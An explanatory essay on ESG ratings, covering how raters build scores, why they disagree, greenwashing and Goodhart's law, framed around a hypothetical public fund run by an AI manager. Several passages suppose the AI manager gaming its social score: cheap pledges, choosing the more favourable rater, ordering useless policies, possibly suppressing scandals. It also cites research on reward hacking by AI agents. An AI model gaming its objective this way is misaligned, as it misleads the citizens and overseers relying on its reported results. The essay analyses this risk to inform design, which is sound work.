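# ESG Ratings, Greenwashing and the Social Goals of an AI-Managed Fund

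## What ESG ratings are and how one could enter an AI fund's objective

An ESG rating is a score or letter grade for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, such as how much it pollutes, how it treats its workers and whether its board is independent of its managers. Specialist firms called raters issue these ratings and sell them mostly to investors. The earliest rater, Eiris, opened in 1983, and the first customers included faith-based organisations, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). Big financial data companies have since bought many of the early raters. MSCI bought KLD in 2010, and Moody's and S&P Global each bought a rater in 2019.

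Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) points out that agencies can check those grades against actual defaults. ESG ratings are harder to check because there is no agreed definition of good ESG performance, and part of what a rater sells is its own interpretation of the term. Six ESG raters that Berg and colleagues compared had an average correlation of 0.54, against 0.99 for credit ratings. Borrowers typically pay for their own credit ratings and can shop around for a lenient agency, while investors generally pay for ESG ratings, which removes that temptation.

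Most ESG ratings measure risks to a company rather than the harm it causes. MSCI's *ESG Ratings* page describes its letter grades, from AAA down to CCC, as a measure of resilience to financially relevant risks, relative to other companies in the same industry. For a company with a bottling plant in a dry region, a water shortage that might shut the plant counts against the company. If the plant dries up its neighbours' wells, that counts only if it is likely to cost the company money, through a lawsuit or a lost permit. Investors call this single materiality. Under double materiality, the rater also counts the company's effect on people and the environment, as S&P Global and ISS do in at least some of their products. An EU regulation that applies from July 2026 requires raters to state whether a rating covers risk, impact or both.

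Pfaff and Utermarck wrote their paper for the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body that surveyed its investor members in October 2025. Fourteen members, which together manage about $28 trillion, answered. The sample is small, so the counts give only a rough picture of how large investors behave. Eleven used ratings from outside raters. Eight used them to comply with mandates, meaning clients' instructions about what a manager may hold, and eight to press companies on their conduct. Six used them to analyse credit and other risks, and only three to analyse impact on the world, although twelve thought a rating ought to cover impact. Nearly all also built their own scores, largely from data they bought from outside providers.

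### From indicators to one number

A rating starts from indicators, which are single items of data such as the tonnes of a chemical a plant released or whether a human-rights policy exists. ERM's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025) explains that some raters ask companies for data directly, while others collect public information and invite the company to review it. MSCI accepts only public information. Its *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) reports that about 65% of the companies in its main world index responded to the review with substantive comments in 2021, up from 27% in 2016.

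LSEG, the group that owns the London Stock Exchange, launched a new ESG score in 2026. *Introducing the LSEG ESG Scores*, by Dodsworth, Schlich and colleagues, describes the method in fairly full detail. LSEG sorts 193 indicators into twelve themes, such as Health & Safety or Water Use. For most themes, it counts how many indicators a company meets and converts the count into a whole number from 0 to 5. It then weights each theme by its importance in the company's line of business: 1 if critical, 0.75 if material, 0.25 if relevant and 0 if not relevant. Weighted averages of the themes give environmental, social and governance scores, and a weighted average of those gives the overall score. To guard against greenwashing, LSEG also caps the score on nearly every theme. For example, a company cannot score above 3 on Health & Safety unless it has reported zero employee deaths for two years running.

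Consider an invented haulage company with one theme each under E, S and G. LSEG treats safety as critical in transport, so Health & Safety has a weight of 1. Suppose energy use has a weight of 0.75 and tax 0.25. The company starts with a score of 3 on all three themes. Its energy score is capped at 3 because it has no numerical target for energy efficiency, and its tax score is capped at 3 because it has never committed to paying tax where it earns its revenue. It then publishes the target and the commitment, and both scores rise to 4. In the same year, its injury rate rises enough to take it out of the best quarter of its peer group, so its safety score falls to 2.

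| Theme | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health & Safety | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Energy & Resource Use | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| Tax Transparency & Accounting | 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Overall score | | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The new total is (1 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ 2 = 3, the same as before. An investor who looks only at the total would not notice that more drivers got hurt while the company posted two promises on its website.

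Any weighted average permits trades of this sort. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, note that one can calculate how many extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a company could emit for each woman it adds to its board without changing its overall score. They suspect that most citizens would find such trades unacceptable. LSEG's caps block some of them, since a haulier with a recent death cannot score above 3 on safety, however good its reporting. But the caps apply within a theme, so companies can still offset a poor score on one theme with a good score on another.

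### Promises, disclosure and outcomes

The haulier's total score could stay the same because the indicators behind it measure different kinds of things. A policy indicator records what a company has promised or put in writing. A disclosure indicator records whether the company publishes a figure, whether or not the figure is good. An outcome indicator records what happened, such as the number of workers injured or tonnes of emissions released. Somebody who wants fewer injuries cares about the outcome, but it is usually much cheaper for a company to write a policy or publish a figure than to reduce injuries.

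Raters rely heavily on indicators that take companies little effort to meet, such as having a policy or setting a target. LSEG classes 172 of its 193 indicators as disclosure, which includes policies and targets, and 21 as performance. Some of the 21 do not measure outcomes, such as the share of a company that has a certified safety management system. MSCI's 2022 document lists 150 metrics for policies and programmes and 20 for performance, with governance counted separately.

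Most of the metrics behind major ESG ratings cover policies and activities that companies report themselves. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to a digest of the study by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Behind ESG ratings*, 68% of the metrics covered self-reported policies and activities, and 30% covered outputs such as emissions, accidents or pay gaps. Only 17% were quantitative measures of output. For labour and human rights, the self-reported share exceeded 80%, according to Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025). These figures are counts of metrics, and the OECD study did not examine how raters weight them. A rater could in principle give heavy weights to its few outcome metrics.

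The treatment of missing data has the same effect. If a company has not disclosed whether it has a policy, MSCI assumes that it has none, and ISS gives its lowest grade to any indicator without enough information. This is a sensible defence against concealment, but it also means a company can raise its score by writing down what it already does.

A company's outcome indicators can improve without any improvement in the world as a whole. Berg and colleagues imagine a small town in Oregon that runs on a one-megawatt hydroelectric plant. Amazon opens a data centre nearby and buys the plant's whole output at a premium, so the town switches to coal power from the grid. Amazon reports zero emissions for the site, but the grid now generates an extra megawatt of coal power.

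### Greenwashing, metric gaming and Goodhart's law

Greenwashing means making a company, fund or product look better for the environment or society than it is. Metric gaming means raising a score without improving the outcome it stands for. The haulier's two pledges would be metric gaming if they led to no change. The terms overlap, but a label on a bottle of detergent can be greenwashing even when no score is involved, and a company can game a rating using only true statements.

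Both depend on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people gain by moving it. Suppose punctual buses are a fair sign of good service until a city starts paying its bus company a bonus for punctuality. A driver who is running late then has a reason to skip the next stop, which improves the punctuality figures but makes the people there wait longer. Berg and colleagues describe how companies might similarly "hit the target, but miss the point" by reaching a required share of disadvantaged groups in management while continuing to mistreat those groups.

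### A fund with a social term

In the hypothetical case considered here, a public fund owns much of an economy's companies on behalf of the citizens. Its AI manager is an AI system that chooses the investments, and perhaps directs the companies, to maximise a stated objective. Public funds already use ESG ratings. MSCI lists sovereign wealth funds among its users, and Dodsworth and colleagues quote a statement by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's fund, that ratings can be useful but that poor transparency about their design limits their value.

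The simplest objective that gives the manager social goals alongside financial ones is

J = R + λS

where J is the number the AI manager maximises, R is financial return, S is a social score and λ (lambda) is the weight on that score. The product λS is the social term. Somebody has to settle what each symbol means in practice.

The definition of R must specify a period and how to account for risk and inflation. Unlike a small investor, the fund could also own most of the sellers in a market. Those sellers could then raise their prices together, which would increase R at the expense of the citizens who own the fund.

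S has to be a single number for the whole portfolio, available on a schedule. The ready-made choice would be an average of the companies' ESG ratings, weighted by the value of the fund's stake in each company.

λ is an exchange rate. With R in percentage points a year and S on a scale from 0 to 5, setting λ at 0.5 means that the public would give up half a percentage point of return for one more point of average score. For a fund of $1 trillion that is $5 billion a year.

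Suppose this fund holds the haulier. Had the company's safety record held steady, the two pledges alone would have raised its score from 3 to 3.5. If every company in the fund gained as much in the same way, S would rise by 0.5 and J by 0.25, the same increase in J as from an extra $2.5 billion of annual return, and the companies would only have to draft some documents. A system that searches well for ways to raise J should find this one early. No intent to deceive is required, because pledges are the easiest way to raise the score.

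An ordinary investor mostly takes companies' ESG scores as given, but the AI manager might be able to dictate the companies' sustainability reports. Having investors pay for ratings also protects the public less here, because the fund buying the rating owns the company being rated. The fund might even own the rater, since MSCI, S&P Global and LSEG are all listed companies.

### Three reasons why a score and the good may part

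Rating firms disagree about what matters, and so would the citizens who own the fund. In the weights that Pfaff and Utermarck collected, governance makes up 27% of a bank's score at Bloomberg and 51% at S&P Global, and neither weighting is an error. Voting may not settle such disagreements, as Berg and colleagues show with a paradox from the 18th-century French thinker Condorcet. Suppose one citizen ranks climate above safety above tax, another ranks safety above tax above climate, and a third ranks tax above climate above safety. A majority then prefers climate to safety, safety to tax, and tax to climate. An AI manager could raise S honestly and still serve priorities that most people do not share.

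**Measurement is noisy.** Even carbon data are largely estimates. Berg and colleagues report that Trucost, a widely used source, had estimated 80% of its figures for emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, and about 95% of its figures for their supply chains. To estimate the noise in whole ratings, they predicted one rater's scores from those of up to seven others and counted what the raters had in common as signal. Noise made up more than 60% of the total score.

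This noise matters a good deal to a fund that maximises ratings. Suppose noise accounts for 60% of the variation between companies and the errors are random and normally distributed. Then a company that scores 2 points above average on a standardised scale is, on average, really only 0.8 points above it, and the other 1.2 points are noise. A fund that buys the top scorers will therefore tend to pick companies whose scores are inflated by chance, even if nobody has cheated. The 60% figure may also understate the raters' error, because if they all believe the same misleading company report, their shared mistake counts as signal.

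**Someone manipulates the score.** This could be a company, a fund manager or the AI manager itself. Manipulation makes the score too favourable, and the incentive to manipulate grows with λ. Averaging several ratings cancels random errors, but it does little to correct errors caused by a misleading report that every rater has read.

A gap between a score and a result can come from random error, manipulation or a disagreement over values, and designers must work out which before they can use the evidence to design S. If a fund mistook a disagreement over values for random error, it would buy more data that would not help. If it mistook manipulation for random error, it would average more ratings and trust the average too much. The most useful evidence comes from cases where something changed. If the reward for a high score goes up, manipulation should grow while random error stays about the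 same size. A disagreement over values would persist even with perfect data.

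## Models of what a rewarded score does to behaviour

The haulage company in the previous section raised its score by publishing two pledges. A small model shows how much of a rise in a score comes from such pledges, how much comes from real improvement, and what the split depends on.

### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose a company can do two things. It can make real improvements, m, such as fitting better brakes to its lorries. It can also work on appearance, g, such as publishing a safety pledge. Its score is

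S = m + βg

where β (beta) is how far a unit of appearance moves the score, compared with a unit of real improvement. If β is 1, the rater cannot tell the two apart. If β is 0, the rater ignores appearance completely. The company earns λ for each point of score, perhaps because investors pay more for its shares. This λ does the same job as the weight on the social score in the fund's objective. Both kinds of effort cost money, and each extra unit costs more than the last, so the company's payoff is

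λS − am²/2 − bg²/2

where a and b set how expensive real improvement and appearance are.

The company adds real improvement and appearance until the next unit of each costs as much as it earns. The next unit of real improvement costs am and earns λ, so m = λ/a. The next unit of appearance costs bg and earns λβ, so g = λβ/b.

Suppose λ = β = 1, a = 4 and b = 1, so that real improvement is four times as expensive as appearance. Then m = 0.25 and g = 1, and the score rises by 1.25 points, of which a fifth is real. Now suppose b falls to 0.1, perhaps because software can draft the policies and reports. Then m stays at 0.25 but g rises to 10, so only about 2% of the gain is real.

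| | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, m | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Appearance, g | 1 | 10 |
| Rise in score | 1.25 | 10.25 |
| Real share of the rise | 20% | 2.4% |
| Spending on real improvement | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Spending on appearance | 0.5 | 5 |

Spending on appearance goes up tenfold when appearance gets ten times cheaper, because the company produces so much more of it.

The real share of the gain is b/(b + aβ²). It does not depend on λ, so a bigger reward increases real improvement and appearance in the same proportion. An outside investor might accept that, since somebody else pays for the appearance. A public fund that owns the companies pays for both. If each unit of real improvement is worth v to the citizens, the fund's net gain is vm minus the two costs, which is largest when λ equals v times the real share. With b at 1, the fund should reward a point of score at a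 fifth of what a point of real improvement is worth. If the reward exceeds two-fifths of that worth, the fund does worse than one with no social term. With b at 0.1, these fractions fall to about 2.4% and 4.9%.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a more general version of this result. A contract that rewards something other than what the employer wants usually falls short of the best achievable outcome, even if the worker does not mind risk.

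### When real work and appearance compete

Real improvement never falls in the two-action model, because the company can always spend more on appearance without spending less on brakes. Staff time is less flexible, so work on appearance can take time away from real safety. Suppose the haulier's safety team has 100 working days a year. A point of real improvement takes four days and a point of appearance takes one. Fewer accidents save the company money, so each point of real improvement is worth 3 to it even without a rating. With no reward for the score, the team spends every day on real safety and achieves 25 points of real improvement.

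Now investors start paying λ per point of score. A day of real work earns (3 + λ)/4 and a day spent on appearance earns λ, so the two are equal when λ is 1. If λ is below 1, all 100 days still go to real work. If λ is above 1, they all go to appearance, and real improvement drops from 25 points to zero while the score rises from 25 to 100.

The switch is this abrupt because the hundredth day of each kind of work achieves as much as the first. If later days achieve less, the team may divide its time, and real improvement shrinks but does not necessarily disappear.

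Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it cannot. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Without any such care, the job is worthless. The contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how much of it goes to speed and how much to care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the contractor some of the bonus, so care falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a flat fee with no bonus.

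They apply the same reasoning to paying teachers by students' test results, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

This result depends on the tasks competing for attention. If work on one makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a stronger reward for the measured one. A haulier that starts recording accidents to publish the figures may notice that most of them happen in one depot. So the case for rewarding disclosure depends partly on whether companies learn from disclosing, which probably varies by topic.

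Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should reward a task less strongly if the tasks it competes with are hard to measure. In the fund's objective, J = R + λS, the return R is much easier to measure than social results. Cutting λ would reduce the gain from gaming S, but it would also give the AI manager more reason to pursue return at society's expense. A flat fee works for the contractor because he will do decent work without a bonus, but a system that only maximises J will ignore anything that does not affect J. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are to restrict the competing activities and to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

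Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this theory to AI agents. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, and its evaluators check only some aspects of its work. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its designers want. As long as the evaluation has some influence, the agent puts less effort than it should into the unchecked aspects, and in some cases none.

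They also prove that evaluators fall behind as an agent gains tools, unless spending on checks grows with the square of the number of tools. This is because tools can interact in pairs, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 20 make 190. An AI manager that trades shares, appoints directors and drafts companies' reports would therefore be much harder to check than one that only trades. But the proof covers only how many aspects of the agent's work go unchecked, not how important they are, and most of them may hardly matter.

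### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In both versions of the haulier's problem, somebody tries to raise the score, but a score can also lose its value when nobody is trying to game it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise described in the previous section: a fund that buys the top-rated companies also selects for ratings that are too high by chance. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking a basketball team by height alone, and suggests that this variant looks the easiest to correct, since a buyer who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust the high ones downward.

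The damage from noise in a score depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, and that harm is more likely when the errors are long-tailed, meaning occasionally enormous. If raters misjudge every company by a few points, the top scorers are still better than average, but if they judge most companies well and a handful have invented their figures, that handful may make up most of the very top of the list.

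Extremal Goodhart happens when a proxy is pushed outside the range where it tracked the goal. Among ordinary mines, fewer reported injuries may well mean safer work. But a mine with thousands of workers that reports no injuries for ten years is more likely to have workers who are afraid to report them than to be safe. A fund that searches for the lowest reported injury rate in the world will find that mine. Averages over ordinary companies give little warning of this, because the relationship between reported injuries and safety holds within the ordinary range and fails abruptly outside it.

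Causal Goodhart happens when whoever uses a proxy intervenes on it. Suppose companies with a written human-rights policy treat their workers better, because careful managers tend both to write policies and to treat people well. An AI manager notices the correlation and orders every company it controls to adopt a policy. Workers gain nothing, and the policy no longer shows which companies have careful managers. This can happen even if the original correlation was accurate and nobody acted in bad faith.

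Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a fund might pay companies for cutting emissions below the previous year's level. A company that expects the scheme has a reason to run its dirtiest boilers hard the year before it starts.

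The fund's AI manager could be fooled by companies, or it could fool the public itself. Marking down high scores corrects for noise, but it would not have stopped the manager from ordering thousands of useless human-rights policies.

### Investors who want green companies

Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib (2024), in *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?*, extend the choice between real improvement and appearance over time. Investors in their model prefer green companies, which can therefore raise money more cheaply, but they see only an environmental score. A company can raise this score immediately through communication, or gradually through real changes as the rater notices them. The lift from communication fades as the truth comes out, partly through the rater's routine work and partly through random scandals that expose some of the gap between the score and the company's real performance.

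A company counts as greenwashing here if its score is already at or above its true value and it communicates more than it improves. It does so, up to a certain level of overrating, if

cost of real change ÷ cost of communication > speed at which the truth comes out ÷ company's discount rate

where the discount rate measures how impatient the company is. Suppose scrutiny closes the gap at a rate of 50% a year and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. It will then greenwash only if real change is more than five times as expensive as communication. In the authors' central calibration the threshold is 5.7, and Cartellier and colleagues set the actual cost ratio at 50, so their simulated companies greenwash.

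Much the same condition holds in the two-action model, where appearance exceeds real improvement when a/b is greater than 1/β. Faster exposure and more patient companies act like a lower β, so β depends on more than the rater's formula, and journalists and regulators can change it.

If the condition holds, peak greenwashing rises in proportion to investors' green preferences. Real greening also rises, as it did in the two-action model. Investors can reduce greenwashing and increase real greening by penalising companies after a scandal reveals that their scores were too high. This penalty changes how companies divide their marginal spending between the two, but not the combined amount. It also does not affect whether the condition holds, so it reduces greenwashing without ending it.

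The penalty also depends on scandals that expose greenwashing. In Cartellier and colleagues' simulations, more frequent and more thorough exposure makes the penalty much more effective, while a more diligent rater adds little once investors already penalise heavily. In the model, a company greenwashes most when its score is accurate, so it starts inflating the score again after a scandal corrects it. Because the model treats scandals as random, it leaves out the risk that the AI manager of a dominant public fund could suppress some of them.

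The favourable results for penalties depend on the penalties falling on companies that greenwash. Cartellier and colleagues contrast their results with a model by Chen, in which stronger green preferences reduce investors' effect on the environment because greenwashing counts against all companies, including honest ones.

They also tested part of their model on 3,769 companies between December 2015 and December 2022. Average environmental communication was positive in 98.8% of months, and companies communicated more when their scores had fallen, as the model predicts. But an honest company with good news might do the same. The authors acknowledge that no robust data exist on how much companies actually cut emissions, so they could not reliably test for greenwashing itself.

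*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) gets closer by comparing pollution records with 228,912 transcripts of US companies' conference calls from 2002 to 2019. It counts vague or evasive wording near environmental terms. Companies that released more toxic chemicals per dollar of sales used more of this language, especially if they were profitable. Among companies with similar pollution, those with more evasive language had higher stock returns and ESG ratings in the short run, and some of these advantages shrank as better information came out. These are associations, and vague wording might sometimes reflect legal caution, but the results fit the idea that companies weigh a quick gain against a later loss.

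They also suggest that scores may be most inflated where conduct is worst. Simple models of noise assume that errors are independent of conduct. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without this assumption.

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled activists who punish companies for publishing good news while hiding bad news. More pressure deters greenwashing but leads some companies to disclose less, and companies with strong records may stop disclosing altogether. Lyon and Maxwell note that activists denounced BP, which advertised its climate efforts, but focused less on Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change. Their model covers only what companies disclose, so it cannot show whether the quieter companies pollute more or less.

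### Why the models cannot supply magnitudes

The 20% and 2% figures in the two-action model follow from values chosen for illustration. With a at 4 and b at 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the real share of the gain from 20% to 96%. Nobody has measured a, b or β for ESG ratings in general, and they surely differ between issues such as tax policy and river pollution. Simulations such as InvestESG have the same limitation, since their designers choose the costs.

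These values are hard to estimate from company data because the data include the ratings themselves. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) measures greenwashing as the gap between how well a company discloses and how much it emits. It scores the same companies' disclosure twice, first with a climate score from CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures, and then with LSEG's environmental score. The factors that seem to explain the gap depend on which score is used, so a researcher who used only one could easily mistake a quirk of the rater for a fact about companies.

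Rewarding the score more may raise or lower real improvement. Real improvement rises with the reward if companies can pay for appearance separately, but it can fall to zero if improvement and appearance compete for the same staff. The models also treat the rater as a fixed formula, although raters are businesses, and Azarmsa and Shapiro have modelled the market for their ratings.

### Predictions to test

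The models do make predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Cheap indicators move first. When a high score becomes more valuable, policies, targets and disclosures should improve sooner than injuries or emissions, and by more. If outcomes move just as quickly, appearance is not as cheap as the models assume.

2. New weights move scores without moving outcomes much. If a rater starts to give water use more weight, companies' water scores should rise faster than their water use falls. The best tests are changes in scoring rules that companies did not ask for.

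3. Scrutiny shifts effort towards real change, provided that somebody punishes what it exposes. Researchers have to measure the outcome to test this, because a company that makes fewer green claims may only have gone quiet.

4. Greenwashing and real improvement rise together as investors care more about scores, if companies can expand both. If real improvement falls instead, that would suggest that the two compete for a limited budget, in which case a larger λ could make the fund's social results worse.

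## Comparisons of raters: how far ESG ratings disagree, and why

The models in the previous section have a single rater with a fixed formula. A real fund would have to choose among several raters, which often disagree about which companies are good. Raters score many of the same companies every year, so the size of the disagreement is fairly easy to measure, but the reason for it is harder to establish. It could come from error, from different ideas of good conduct, or from raters usefully looking at different things.

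### How far apart the ratings are

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg and colleagues compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores move exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated.

Correlations between the six raters' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across the 15 pairs. Sustainalytics and Moody's agreed most closely, while KLD and MSCI agreed least with the other raters.

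| | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall ESG rating | 0.54 |
| Environmental score | 0.53 |
| Social score | 0.42 |
| Governance score | 0.30 |
| Credit ratings, for comparison | 0.99 |

The credit figure is only a rough benchmark. Berg and colleagues calculated it from data in a 1998 study, after converting the letter grades to whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which the variation shared by two raters was nearly 82% for credit ratings and 13% for ESG ratings. Those shares correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.36, so the gap between credit and ESG ratings is large on either estimate.

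Suppose two raters each score the same 1,000 companies and the scores are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.54, only about 35 of the first rater's top 100 companies would also be in the second rater's top 100. With a correlation of 0.99, about 90 would be. Berg and colleagues found companies in Sustainalytics' top 10% that other raters placed below average.

An AI manager free to choose its rater could exploit this disagreement. If it used the higher of the two scores for each company, the average score would rise by 0.38 standard deviations without any change in the companies or the portfolio.

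These figures are more than a decade old. Berg and colleagues got similar results with 2017 data, and Kim and colleagues found that disagreement among four raters over 1,742 companies stayed fairly stable from 2013 to 2019. But the products have changed since then, so current ratings may agree more or less than the ones in the table. Sustainalytics has moved to a rating of unmanaged risk, and its older scores end in 2019. Refinitiv now belongs to LSEG, whose new score dates from 2026.

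### Scope, measurement and weight

Suppose rater A scores a haulier 2 out of 5 for safety and 4 for energy use, and averages the two to get 3. Rater B could reach a different overall score in any of the following ways.

| Source of divergence | What rater B does differently | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Also covers lobbying, where the haulier scores 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement | Judges safety by how many drivers took a safety course, and gives it 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
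| Weight | Lets safety count for three-quarters of the total | 3 | 2.5 |

Real raters differ in all of these ways at once, and they also organise their data differently. To compare them, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators behind the six ratings, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv. They sorted the indicators into 64 categories by topic, regardless of how each rater measured the topic. The water category, for example, includes Refinitiv's indicators for water use, recycling and discharges, Sustainalytics' indicators for water intensity and management programmes, and a single MSCI indicator for how a company manages water stress. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters, and three raters had no indicators on tax.

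Berg and colleagues averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then looked for the weights on these scores that best reproduced each rater's published ratings. A simple weighted sum explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and 99% in KLD's, with the other raters in between.

Using these weights, they could divide the difference between any two ratings into three parts. Scope divergence comes from categories that only one rater covers. To find measurement divergence, they applied identical weights to both raters' scores in the shared categories, so that any remaining difference had to come from the scores themselves. Weight divergence is the remainder. Across the 15 pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

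MSCI strongly influences these averages. Its exposure scores show how much an issue matters to a particular company. No other rater has an equivalent, so these scores count as scope, although they work much like weights. Across the ten pairs without MSCI, the averages are 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight.

Differences in weight account for only a small share of the disagreement, which is surprising because raters' priorities differ a great deal. KLD gave most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, and Moody's to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. A public fund could let citizens vote on how much safety should count relative to climate, but it would still have to decide which rater's safety score to trust.

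Raters disagree even about simple facts. Their scores for whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative that publishes its member list, had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.59 for whether the chief executive also chairs the board. The average correlation for water was 0.36, and Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Overall ratings agree more than most of these categories do, partly because some differences cancel out in the total.

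Some measurement divergence comes from raters choosing different indicators rather than from error. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases, and they could disagree even if both had accurate figures.

The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. Supply Chain is a single category, so two raters who examine different parts of a supply chain are counted as measuring the same thing differently. With a broader set of 26 topics from an accounting standards body, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. Under an alternative statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. The finding that weight matters little is more robust than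 the exact split between scope and measurement.

### The rater effect

A rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

A rater's overall view of a company can influence the score it gives that company in each category. This rater effect can be measured by testing how well different facts predict a category score. The company's identity alone explains 22% of the variation. Allowing each rater its own overall view of each company raises this to 38%. The increase of 16 percentage points is the rater effect, or 15 points after accounting for companies that really are better in some categories than in others.

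One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so a good impression of a company influences every score the analyst gives it. Another, which S&P suggested to the researchers, is that some raters will not give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, whatever its actual performance. A company that answers every question will then look better in every category.

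The rater effect means that a rater's errors about a company are often in the same direction, so adding up dozens of categories removes less error than it would if the errors were independent. The effect probably also helps explain why weights matter so little, because changing the weights hardly changes the total when a rater's scores for a company are all high or all low.

### Peer groups

Kim and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between raters remains after averaging over whole industries. Disagreement about industries was about 42% as large as disagreement about companies within them, and about two-thirds as large for environmental scores. Averaging should remove much of the effect of random errors about individual companies, so such errors probably don't cause most of the disagreement.

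One explanation for part of the disagreement is that raters use different peer groups. Most raters score a company relative to others in its industry, but they define industries differently. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI compares it with other tobacco companies. S&P also has a tobacco group, but in 2014 it contained nine companies and MSCI's contained 36.

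S&P ranked the mining company Barrick first of 26 companies in metals and mining. MSCI put it in a narrower group for precious metals, where it came third of 12. MSCI also scored metal mining companies much lower in general, with an average of −1.14 on a standardised scale, against +0.12 at S&P. For securities firms, whose conduct seems harder to observe, the two averages were only 0.13 apart.

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of peer groups with a simulation that used figures both Refinitiv and S&P report for the same metrics. When the raw figures were nearly identical, peer groups accounted for about 30% of the disagreement between industries, and most of the rest came from the formulas that turn figures into scores. When the raw figures differed a lot, for example because one rater used total emissions and the other used emissions relative to revenue, peer groups had about half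 as large an effect as the differences in the data.

A widely used industry classification changed in 2014, 2016 and 2018, reshuffling some peer groups and allowing a further test. Raters disagreed more about the affected industries afterwards, but hardly more about individual companies.

Relative scores work especially badly for a fund that owns much of an economy. Refinitiv scored each category as a percentile rank within an industry, so a fund that held every company in an industry in equal amounts would always have an average rank of about 50. If all the companies halved their injuries, S would not change. The AI manager could raise S only by shifting money towards higher-ranked companies, which would not by itself make anyone safer.

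More disclosure would not necessarily reduce disagreement among raters. Kim and colleagues found more disagreement about industries among private companies, which publish less, and suggest that raters rely on industry benchmarks when they lack data. But *Understanding the Dispersion of Environmental Scores across Industrial Sectors* (Peña, Desender and Guo, 2026) reports that Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found more disagreement about companies that disclose more. Both findings could be true, since a longer report gives raters more to interpret differently.

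Peña and colleagues also separate disagreement between raters from variation within one rater's scores. A company that pollutes rivers but uses little energy should get a low score for pollution and a high score for energy use. That variation is useful, and a single total hides it.

### Which companies look like greenwashers

Disagreement between raters carries over into research on greenwashing. For example, *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, by Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, calculates the gap between disclosure and emissions for 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industrials and utilities in 2023.

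Membership of a leading stock index such as the FTSE 100 was the clearest predictor of greenwashing when greenwashing was measured using CDP's disclosure scores. Members' greenwashing gaps were 0.78 points wider, on a standardised scale, than those of similar companies outside the indices. When LSEG's environmental score was used for the same companies, the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

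The two versions of the gap had a correlation of 0.54. If the gaps were normally distributed, only about seven of the 20 worst companies on one version would also be among the 20 worst on the other. Because both versions use the same emissions figures, the two disclosure scores must agree even less than the gaps.

Companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps on both versions, and Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki regard this as their most robust finding. But some of that consistency is to be expected, because switching to renewable power usually lowers a company's reported emissions, and both versions of the gap have the same emissions component.

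### Raters who specialise

Low correlations can also be a sign of a healthy market. If one rater measures emissions perfectly, another measures workplace safety perfectly, and clean companies are no safer than dirty ones, the two ratings will have a correlation of zero. An investor who buys both will know exactly how each company performs on emissions and safety.

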